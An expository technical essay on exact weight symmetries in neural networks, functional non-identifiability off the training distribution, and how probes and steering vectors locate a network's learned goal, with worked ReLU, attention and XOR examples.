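# Exact Weight Symmetries and Off-Distribution Divergence in Locating a Network's Learned Goal

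## Weights, functions and goals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called its weights. The program passes an input (a picture, a sentence, the layout of a maze) through layers of simple units that multiply by the weights and add up the results, and it produces an output such as a label, the next word or a move. Programmers decide how many units there are and how they connect, but a training algorithm sets the weights. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs score well on a large set of examples.

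Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so nobody can look up what goal, if any, the trained network pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its makers selected it for, from its goal, which is what the system itself searches for. A bottle cap has a purpose, keeping water in the bottle, but no goal. A trained network may have both, and they may differ.

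A network's weights determine a function, which assigns an output to every possible input. That function has particular values on the training inputs. An observer attributes a goal to the network based on all of its behaviour or only the part they have seen. Each of these steps can take many different starting points to the same result, so an observer cannot recover the exact starting point from the result alone.

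### From weights to behaviour

In this section, θ denotes the weights and f denotes the function they compute, meaning the outputs for every possible input, including inputs nobody will ever supply. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the mapping from θ to f the realization map. Many weight settings give the same function, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) also notes. The simplest reason is that the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them together with their connections changes θ but not f.

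The fibre of a function f is the set of all weight settings that compute f. An exact symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the network's output unchanged on every possible input, so the new weights are in the same fibre as the old ones.

A fibre can be more complicated than the swapping example suggests when a network has more hidden units than its function needs, as *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) works out for one family of networks. The same small change in weights can also affect two points in one fibre differently. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) gives the example of a single unit that outputs ax + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. With a = 0, the output is always zero whether b is 0 or −1. Raising b slightly makes the output positive in the first case but leaves it at zero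 in the second, so the two settings may compute different functions once training resumes.

The next map restricts f to the training distribution, which is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which training examples come. This discards everything the network does on inputs outside that range, which are called off-distribution. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained in mazes, where it is rewarded for reaching a door and every door happens to be red. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the first network heads for the door and the second for the red object.

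Real networks show the same gap. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer (the design behind current language models) on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the network openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and have probability zero in training. The network still balanced the counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers also trained two models with an extra signal, one pushing for balanced counts and the other against. Both reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the counts at very different rates. Because the researchers added that signal on purpose, the experiment establishes that functions differing in this way exist and score equally well, but not how often ordinary training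 produces them.

Approximate functional non-identifiability means that several functions fit the training distribution equally well, or nearly so, but disagree off it. Nearly equal fit is included because strange inputs realistically have a tiny probability rather than zero. Reizinger and colleagues prove that this matters for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take an idealised text distribution that has this ability and construct another that lacks it on sufficiently long prompts, and the two can be arbitrarily close on the usual measure of fit.

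### How much of the input space a symmetry respects

The word "symmetry" covers weaker things than exact symmetry, and the differences decide what follows off-distribution. Zhao and colleagues' strictest notion requires

$$f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every input } x,$$

where g is any change from a family that allows chaining and undoing. That is exact symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adopts the same strict notion and remarks that definitions in the literature vary in the set of inputs they cover.

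A data-dependent symmetry is a change of weights that preserves the network's outputs on a chosen batch of inputs. The change may depend on the batch, and outputs on other inputs may change. One construction in the survey preserves the output for a single data point at a time.

A distribution symmetry only has to preserve an average over the distribution. In a small case of the survey's example, a network with two input features outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its error is output minus target, and the second feature averages zero over the training inputs. Changing w₂ by any amount shifts the output on almost every input but leaves the average error the same, because the overshoots and undershoots cancel. So a distribution symmetry can alter behaviour even inside the training distribution. Most training losses do not cancel like this. If the loss is never negative and reaches zero only at the right answer,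 two networks with zero average loss must agree on essentially all training inputs but can still differ off-distribution.

Every exact symmetry is also a symmetry in both weaker senses, but a symmetry in either weaker sense need not be exact. According to the survey, networks related by a distribution symmetry should perform similarly within that distribution, but are not guaranteed to do so on another. Only exact symmetry guarantees the same behaviour off-distribution. A symmetry that preserves the loss for every input can still change the function. For example, some losses depend only on the inner products between pairs of outputs, so rotating all the outputs together changes the function but leaves the loss the same.

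### What counts as a goal

A goal here means a ranking of outcomes that explains choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made each model choose between pairs of them. A ranking exists if the choices are complete (for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (a chooser that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). Each outcome can then be given a number, called its utility, that is higher for preferred outcomes. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the same ranking, so only the order carries information. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. This is good evidence that a ranking fits the models' answers to a questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that it explains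 their actions.

The ranking has to be over outcomes, because if it could be over the network's own actions, everything would have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* by excluding actions from the variables a utility function may refer to. Their measure is how much better one predicts a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the improvement in average log-probability is 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always does. They concede that the measure works on-distribution, and that a goal which predicts behaviour well there may be spurious and fail after a shift.

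We therefore need a notion that also covers inputs outside the training distribution. The behavioural content of a goal is everything about it that shows in what the network does on at least one possible input. Two goals with the same behavioural content can still be specified differently, since more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a system's goals can be identified objectively. A mouse in a maze might want cheese, a particular piece of cheese, or just something yellow. They see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, and conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe the fit between a model and a system. The difficulty is real, but it is not equally bad for every pair of goals. Putting a lemon in the maze can distinguish wanting cheese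 from wanting something yellow. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour on every possible input, an observer can treat them as one goal without losing any predictive power.

### Where a goal sits and what it is a goal for

Locating a goal means finding the weights, units or directions of activity that carry it and, separately, identifying what the goal is. Researchers mainly use two tools for this. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that they fit to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. A steering direction is a vector v that they add to that activity to change what the network does. This replaces the activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

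Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had the language model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, computed utilities from its choices, and fitted a linear probe to predict those utilities from internal activity. On tasks outside the fitting set, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87. They then added the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. Over the range of strengths they tested, the chance that the model picked the boosted task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. This is an unusually strong answer to the question of where in a network a goal is located.

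One direction can represent "good by current standards" while the standards change, so finding it does not settle what the goal is for. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15), but a probe fitted on the assistant still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. This correlation is modest, but it would have been negative if the probe had only tracked the assistant's preferences. Steering along the same direction also changed the choices of all six personas tested.

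The evidence about location is often weaker. *Line of Sight* (2025) cautions that probes can pick up features the network never uses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes recovered a map of the agent's and the goal's positions in a grid world, but overwriting the internal activity did not reliably change the agent's moves.

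A goal may also not be located in any single set of components. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) that carry a coding model's next sub-goal, such as checking for palindromes. These 122 were enough for the model to carry out the sub-goal when most other heads in the upper layers were cut off from its description. Yet cutting off only the 122 left performance largely intact, and performance dropped sharply only when a broader set of 250 was cut off. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that steering directions are not unique either. To a first approximation, adding any vector that has no effect on later layers to a steering vector v gives a different direction with the same effect.

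### The claim under test

The claim is that exact weight symmetries only relabel a network's coordinates and leave the behavioural content of its goal intact. On this view, the serious obstacle to saying what the goal is is approximate functional non-identifiability, where functions that nearly match on the training distribution can diverge outside it.

The first half is nearly true by definition when the question is what a goal aims at. If two sets of weights give the same f on every input, they give the same choices, and any ranking that explains the choices of one explains those of the other. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a theorem close to the literal wording. Under some regularity assumptions, if two models are behaviourally equivalent, an invertible linear map plus a shift carries the final-layer activity of one to that of the other.

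A common way to find important components is to compare the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in their weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, where components can be rescaled independently, changing the weights can put these raw scores in any order without changing the network's function. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly. A less sweeping reading is that raw weights are a poor guide to the task when many settings compute the same function, and that the networks' answers to a fixed list of inputs would have revealed it.

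The other worry is further training, since Reizinger and colleagues argue that networks with identical functions can diverge under fine-tuning. They cite an experiment in which models with equal pre-training loss differed by 10% in accuracy on a later task. Because equal loss is a weaker condition than equal function, the experiment supports the argument but does not quite prove it. The single unit with b = 0 or b = −1 is a clearer example. The first half of the claim can be relied on only for a network whose weights have stopped changing.

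The second half is more of an empirical conjecture. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with equivalent training performance can compute their outputs in essentially different ways and generalise differently, so standard testing cannot give assurance about widely deployed systems. How serious this is for goals depends on which functions training reaches, and on whether those functions differ in their goals or only in how well they pursue them.

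Each kind of freedom can be judged by which pairs of goals it leaves indistinguishable, such as "reach a door" and "reach something red". An exact symmetry makes these two no harder to tell apart, because rewriting the weights doesn't change the network's moves in any maze, including one with a blue door. Agreement on the training mazes, where the doors are red, does leave the two goals indistinguishable, and adding more mazes with red doors will not help.

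## A small network rewritten without changing its choices

The first half of the claim is easy to check on a network small enough to write out in full. Suppose a network chooses between options, and its input for each option is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), the option's two features. The network has two hidden units and gives the option a score:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

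ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network picks whichever option scores higher. The option (1, 2) scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the option (0, 3) scores 3, so it picks (1, 2). When the features are positive, one point of x₁ counts as much as two points of x₂ in the network's ranking of options.

Now swap the two hidden units, so that unit 1 reads x₂ and unit 2 reads x₁. Then multiply the weight going into unit 1 by 3 and divide the weight coming out of it by 3. The rewritten network computes

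$$s(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_2) + 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

For the option (1, 2), unit 1 now outputs 6 and unit 2 outputs 1, so the score is 6/3 + 2 = 4, as before. The option (0, 3) still scores 3. Every other option also keeps its score, including those with negative features, because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z) for any z.

The two networks still differ unit by unit. Unit 1 carries x₁ in the original and x₂ in the copy. The outgoing weights of units 1 and 2 are 2 and 1 in the original but 1/3 and 2 in the copy, so someone looking only at the last layer might think x₁ counts six times as much as x₂ in the copy. Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight corrects this, giving 1 × 2 = 2 for x₁ and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for x₂, the same 2-to-1 ratio as in the original.

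### The transport rule

Let h be the column of hidden activities, here ReLU(x₁) above ReLU(x₂). The copy's activities are gh, where the matrix g does both the swap and the rescaling:

$$g=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad gh=\begin{pmatrix}3h_2\\h_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A linear probe p reads the number p·h. A new probe p′ reads the same number from the copy if p′·gh = p·h for every h. This requires p′ᵀg = pᵀ, so

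$$p' = g^{-\mathsf T}p,$$

where g^(−T) is the inverse of g, transposed. Steering directions follow a different rule. Adding v to the original activity gives h + v, and the counterpart of that in the copy is g(h + v) = gh + gv. So v′ = gv. Putting the two rules together,

$$p'\cdot v' = p^{\mathsf T}g^{-1}g\,v = p\cdot v,$$

which means that a push along the steering direction moves the probe's reading by the same amount in both networks.

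In the example, the probe (2, 1) reads the score. The probe's rule, g^(−T), turns it into (1/3, 2), which are the copy's own outgoing weights. The steering direction (0, 1) adds one point of x₂ and raises the score of the option (1, 2) from 4 to 5. In the copy, g turns this direction into (3, 0), which moves the activities from (6, 1) to (9, 1) and gives the same score, 9/3 + 2 = 5. Applying the probe's rule to the steering direction would add (1/3, 0) instead and give a score of about 4.11. This mistake would have no effect for swaps, sign flips and rotations, because for them g^(−T) and g are the same matrix.

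So if a goal is correctly located in one network, it is also located in every copy that a known g connects to that network. The unit's index and the scale of its activity may differ between copies. Its sign may also differ with some activation functions. An activation function is the fixed function, such as ReLU, that a unit applies to its weighted sum. A claim such as "Unit 1 carries x₁" therefore needs to specify the copy.

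The rule also works on language models. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, relabelled the internal coordinates of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, using random swaps and sign flips. Steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, carried over by the rule, had the same effects as before to within 0.00003 on average, even though the ten largest coordinates of each vector had almost no overlap with the original ten. Sweeney also moved a small set of add-on weights with which Qwen2.5-1.5B classified sentiment with 94.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 94.4% after the full rule was applied, but 52.3% when Sweeney applied the swaps without the sign flips, about the same as for the model without the add-on. These tests confirm the algebra, but they don't show how to find g when nobody has recorded it, because Sweeney made the copies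 and so knew g exactly.

Methods that ignore the rule can give badly wrong results. *Same Function, Different Gradients* rescaled the attention heads of a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then used raw gradient size to choose 22 heads to delete from each version. The two lists differed in only four heads, but one pruned network scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, the largest gap in 14 such comparisons. When the paired weights were balanced before measuring, the method chose the same heads in both versions. Gradients with respect to the input avoid this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes.

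### Which rewritings each architecture allows

A layer's activation function decides which changes can pass through it. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, state the condition for a linear change A of a layer's weighted sums. The activation function σ has to turn it into some linear change B of the outputs,

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every } z,$$

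and the next layer's weights can then undo B.

Permutations always pass when all the units in a layer share one activation function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, also leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A negative factor fails because ReLU(−2) is 0, not −ReLU(2). Each unit therefore contributes a continuous curve of equivalent weights, and quantities computed from the weights can vary along it. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that a standard method of estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are gives different results for two copies with identical predictions. If a larger system deferred to a human whenever this estimate was high, rewriting the network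 could change what the system does. The exact symmetry preserves only the network's own outputs, so any tool that uses the weights needs a separate check.

For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, the allowed changes are permutations and sign flips. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming weights reverses the sign of its activation. Reversing the sign of all its outgoing weights too cancels this change, so the network's output stays the same. Rescaling by 3 would fail because tanh flattens out, so tanh(3z) is not 3·tanh(z).

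Attention heads can be rewritten in many more ways without changing their output. For each word, a head computes a query vector and a key vector, and the inner product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much information flows between them. The head then takes a weighted average of the words' value vectors and passes it through an output matrix. Because no nonlinear function is applied to the query or the key before the inner product, replacing the query q with Uq and the key k with U^(−T)k, for any invertible matrix U, leaves the inner product unchanged, for the same reason that p·v stayed the same above. A second invertible matrix can be applied to the values and undone in the output matrix, and the heads can be reordered.

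Many current language models restrict the first of these freedoms by using rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the words' positions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that U must then commute with these rotations. The rotations act on pairs of coordinates, so U can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 128 dimensions, this cuts the query–key freedom from 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128. The freedom between values and outputs is unaffected. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for coordinates in which a model degrades less when its numbers are stored at low precision, rotates the values but leaves the queries and keys alone because their remaining freedom is too small to help.

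The widest-reaching change rotates the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds its result to. According to *ARO* (2026), every matrix that reads from the stream and every matrix that writes to it must rotate together. Whether this leaves the network's outputs exactly unchanged depends on the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer reads it.

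RMSNorm, a common version of that step, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect this division. But RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. If the gains are 1 and 2, applying them and then rotating by 45 degrees gives a different result from rotating first. Sweeney proves that when no two coordinates have the same gains at every layer, the only rotations or reflections that leave the gains in place are those that swap coordinates and flip signs. This condition held in all five public models whose gains Sweeney checked. Absorbing the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices first, as some compression methods do, makes any rotation possible again.

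LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) before rescaling. Flipping the sign of the second entry changes the input to (3, −1) and the result to (2, −2), which is not a sign-flipped version of (1, −1). Individual sign flips therefore fail with LayerNorm, and only permutations and flipping the whole stream still work. Sweeney tried the permitted changes on seven models, and no raw output score moved by more than about 0.00013. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the scores by as much as 105.8.

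### Privileged bases and full coordinate freedom

These differences affect what it means to say that a goal is in one unit. ReLU allows units to be swapped or rescaled but not mixed, because the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs. If two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, the first is 0 and the second is 1. So if one hidden unit in the scoring network carries x₁ alone, one unit still does after any swap or rescaling. Inside a head's value vectors, whether one coordinate carries x₁ alone depends on the choice of coordinates, because an invertible change can put any chosen direction into a single coordinate or spread it over all of them.

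A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture makes special. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares it to memory in a computer. A processor that operates on bytes makes programs likely to keep each piece of information in whole bytes. Similarly, an activation function that acts on units one at a time makes training likely to line features up with units. Olah argues that interpretability needs a way to split activity into parts that people can understand separately, and units that line up with features would provide one. This alignment is only a tendency, though, and the axes are a poor guide for the many units that respond to several unrelated things.

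One could try to avoid depending on axes by accepting only findings that remain true under every reversible change of coordinates at every hidden layer, including curved changes that no rewriting of the weights could carry out. In the scoring network, this standard rejects the claim that "a single coordinate carries the score". If the new hidden coordinates are 2h₁ + h₂ and h₂, the first carries the whole score, so the claim is true in these coordinates but false in the original ones.

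Very little passes. Near any particular activity, a smooth layer acts like a matrix, and reversible changes of coordinates on its two sides can turn that matrix into any other of the same size and rank (the number of independent directions in its output). The step from hidden activity to score has rank 1, as does the corresponding step in a network that scores h₁ + 100h₂, which has a very different goal. In isolation, the two steps are the same up to a change of coordinates.

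Some larger-scale structure survives, such as whether the activities that lead to a given output form a line or a closed loop. Sparsity, meaning that each part depends on only a few others, does not survive, because one can always choose coordinates that make a layer's function sparse. If any change of coordinates is allowed, the network's goal keeps the same behavioural content, since the inputs and outputs stay fixed, but almost nothing remains that would count as the goal's location. Interpretability therefore needs a narrower set of allowed changes. The architecture's exact symmetries are a natural choice, since anything they alter cannot matter to the function. Other restrictions could come from structure in the data or from the way training starts and proceeds.

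### Whether the list is complete

The catalogued symmetries change a network's weights without changing its function, but they may not reach the function's whole fibre, which is the set of all weight settings that compute it. If they do, the symmetries are complete, and a known kind of change relates any two networks with the same function.

Two tanh networks with the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips of their hidden units, under conditions that rule out idle units and units that duplicate or cancel each other. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for one hidden layer, and Fefferman's work covers deeper networks. A network with one hidden layer of three tanh units that meets the conditions has exactly 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent weight settings.

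The two-unit scoring network is simple enough that we can find by hand every weight change that preserves its score. The score has a crease (a place where the slope jumps) along the line x₁ = 0 and another along x₂ = 0. Each ReLU unit makes one crease, so each line must come from a different unit. Each unit must be active on the positive side of its line, because the score is flat where both features are negative, and a unit active there would add a slope that the other unit, which depends only on the other feature, couldn't cancel. The size of each jump fixes the product of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The only changes that preserve the score are therefore swapping the two units and multiplying a unit's incoming weight by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weight by the same number.

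The same result holds for almost all ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that earlier work has also classified the exceptions, in which several units combine into a single linear function. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) covers the one-hidden-layer case.

Deeper ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are exact but aren't built from swaps and rescalings. One source is that every layer after the first receives only non-negative inputs. Suppose the scoring network is the second stage of a deeper one, with inputs a and b. Its ReLUs then change nothing, and the score is 2a + b. A different pair of units, computing a + b and a, gives the same score with outgoing weights of 1 and 1. The transport rule still works and turns the probe (2, 1) into (1, 1). But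 one of the units now mixes the two inputs, so ReLU keeps the units separate less well than it seemed to.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proved that some weight settings have no hidden symmetries, provided no layer is narrower than the input. Its experiments with freshly initialised networks suggest that the chance of having none falls towards 0 with depth and rises towards 1 with width. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended the theorem to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Each of these architectures has a whole region of weight settings where swaps and rescalings are the only symmetries. In that region, the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. With biases, the scoring network has nine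 weights and two hidden units, which leaves seven. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not trained networks. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where hidden symmetries remain even though no unit can be removed, so cutting a network down to its smallest size doesn't guarantee a unique description.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues identify another mechanism, in which every second-layer unit is switched off along a first-layer unit's crease. The crease then doesn't appear in the output, so the function doesn't determine it. They describe the complete fibres of typical three-layer networks with a bottleneck, and give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. They also construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers has only the standard symmetries but the whole network has more, so checking a network layer by layer can miss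 some symmetries.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a complete answer for non-degenerate ReLU networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. They translate each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of that logic turn one formula into the other. One axiom concerns addition capped at 1, and says that the grouping makes no difference:

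$$\min(1,\ \min(1,\,x+y)+z) = \min(1,\ x+\min(1,\,y+z)).$$

This equation shows a limit of the transport rule. A network built on the left-hand side caps x + y in its first layer and passes z along, while one built on the right-hand side caps y + z and passes x along. On the inputs (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), the left-hand network has the same first-layer activity, since x + y is 1 and z is 0 both times. The right-hand network's activity differs because it still carries x. So no matrix g, or any other function, maps the left-hand network's activity to the right-hand network's. A first-layer probe for x can work in the right-hand network but not in the left-hand one, although the two give the same output on every input in the range.

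So the claim that an exact symmetry "only relabels coordinates" is too strong for deep ReLU networks. Exact symmetries always preserve a goal's behavioural content, but the transport rule maps its location from one network to the other only when the two networks' activities correspond. This limit doesn't make it harder to say what the goal is. The earlier theorem that behaviourally equivalent models have linearly related activity is about the final layer, so it doesn't conflict with this example.

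Tran and colleagues prove that the list is complete for a single attention layer with rotary encoding, and they cite an earlier proof for a layer without it. The earlier theorem requires that every weight matrix has full rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product, which is true of almost all weight settings. For deep networks with ordinary attention, it was still unknown whether the list is complete when Shahverdi and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and their analysis leaves out the skip connections that create the residual stream.

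The theorems hold for "almost all" weights, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if weights are drawn at random, but training doesn't draw them at random. Shahverdi and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce images using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and many of its first-layer units came in pairs with opposite weights. Since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, such a pair can pass a signal through as if there were no activation function. This is one of the degenerate arrangements that the theorems exclude.

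The theorems also require exact equality. Adding a third unit with an outgoing weight of one millionth to the scoring network hardly changes the scores of ordinary options, whatever feature that unit responds to. Two such networks can therefore be practically indistinguishable even though their third units respond to entirely different features. A completeness theorem treats them as two different functions and puts no limit on how far apart their weights may be. It is even less useful for two networks that agree on the training data but choose differently elsewhere, because these don't share a fibre.

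## One function with different internal geometry

Every hidden unit in the rewritten scoring network had a counterpart in the original. Networks with more hidden units than their function needs have further exact symmetries, some of which add activity that has no counterpart in the original. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that exact symmetries only relabel coordinates. It also matters in practice because researchers often compare the internal activity of two networks, or of a network and a brain, to infer what each one computes.

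Researchers usually compare representational geometry, the pattern of similarities between the internal activities that different inputs produce. A common measure of similarity is the inner product h(x)·h(x′) of the activities for two inputs. A table of these inner products for every pair of inputs describes a network's geometry, and the correlation between two networks' tables measures how alike their geometries are.

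Swapping units, flipping signs and rotating the activity all leave the inner products unchanged. Other exact symmetries do change the geometry.

### Scaling, duplicating and adding units

The original scoring network gives the options (1, 2), (0, 3) and (3, 0) scores of 4, 3 and 6. Its hidden activities equal the features, so (1, 2) has a similarity of 6 with (0, 3) and 3 with (3, 0). Tripling the incoming weight of the x₁ unit and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 leaves all the scores unchanged. The similarity with (0, 3) also stays at 6, but the similarity with (3, 0) rises to 27, so (1, 2) is now more similar to (3, 0) than to (0, 3).

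Duplicating a unit has a similar effect. If three identical units replace the x₁ unit, each with an outgoing weight of 2/3, the similarity with (3, 0) becomes 9. Duplication works with any activation function, whereas scaling by 3 requires one like ReLU.

The remaining operation adds units without changing the score on any input. It can add two units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions cancel, or a single unit with an outgoing weight of zero. In both cases, the new units' activities still enter every inner product.

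In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe, Braun and Grant prove that a broad class of exact symmetries acts on hidden activity only through these three operations, their reverses and reordering. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU networks, it splits every similarity into two parts:

$$h(x)\cdot h(x') = \underbrace{\sum_i \gamma_i\, f_i(x)\,f_i(x')}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \delta_k\, u_k(x)\,u_k(x')}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

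The essential part comes from units whose creases appear in the network's function. The auxiliary part comes from units whose creases cancel out and from units with constant activity. The numbers γ and δ are positive, and scaling can give them any positive values. The function therefore determines which creases need at least one unit, but not how much each crease counts in the geometry or what auxiliary activity accompanies it.

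### Six ways to compute XOR

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, the task of answering 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. They coded the inputs as −1 and 1 and trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units, starting each from different random weights. The 296 networks that reached almost zero loss fell into six types.

In three of the types (140 networks), the output depends only on the difference x₂ − x₁. In the other three (156 networks), it depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Both kinds give the correct output on the four training inputs. At (0, 0), which is not a training input, the idealised version of every difference type outputs 0 and that of every sum type outputs 1.

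The geometries are easy to calculate from the published weights for the six types. In one difference network, the six pairs of training inputs have similarities of 0, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 4. In one sum network, the same pairs have similarities of 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is −0.03.

We can add two units to the difference network. Both copy the same unit of the sum network at three times its activity, and their outgoing weights cancel, so they don't affect the output. The similarities become 0, 4, 2, 36, 72 and 76, because the added units dominate the original ones.

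| Networks compared | Same function? | Correlation of geometries |
|---|---|---|
| Difference network and sum network | No | −0.03 |
| Difference network without and with the extra pair | Yes | 0.02 |
| Difference network with the extra pair and sum network | No | 0.998 |

Matching these networks by their internal geometry would pair the wrong ones. The two networks with a correlation of 0.998 give opposite outputs at (0, 0), while the two with a correlation of 0.02 give the same output on every possible input. Training produced the two-unit solutions, but the extra pair was constructed deliberately. The example proves that similarity in geometry and similarity in function can diverge this much, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

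Adding hidden units widens the range of internal geometries a network can have while computing the same function, up to limits that Theiss and colleagues prove are the same for every function. If a researcher compares geometries on ten typical images, 44 hidden units more than the function needs are enough for one version of the network to have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 with any chosen pattern of similarities, and for another to have a correlation arbitrarily close to −1. The range is narrower for low-dimensional inputs. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, for example, no ReLU network can make −1 and 1 more similar to each other than their average similarity to 0.

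Deeper networks allow the same operations in each layer and can also have the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues studied, so their internal geometry can vary at least as much without changing the function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a related problem in which symmetries in the inputs can make many representations functionally equivalent even though their similarity tables differ.

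Swaps, sign flips and rotations can fairly be called "relabelling" because they leave the geometry unchanged. Scaling and duplication change the geometry but not the information, since a suitably adjusted linear probe can still recover anything that one could recover before. Adding units can add information, because if the new units respond to something the old ones did not, no matrix g maps the smaller network's activity to the larger one's. None of these changes affects the behavioural content of the network's goal.

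### A "goal" in units that cancel

The maze network that was rewarded for reaching red doors gives a concrete case. Let d be 1 if an object is a door and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if it is red and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network heads for whichever object has the higher score

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + 5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(r) - 5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(r).$$

The network has one door unit and two red units. A blue door scores 1 and a red object that isn't a door scores 5 − 5 = 0, so the network picks the door. The red units' contributions cancel, so removing both units would change none of the network's choices. But the red units have the largest outgoing weights, and a probe fitted to the hidden activity detects redness correctly every time. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this evidence that redness is part of the network's goal.

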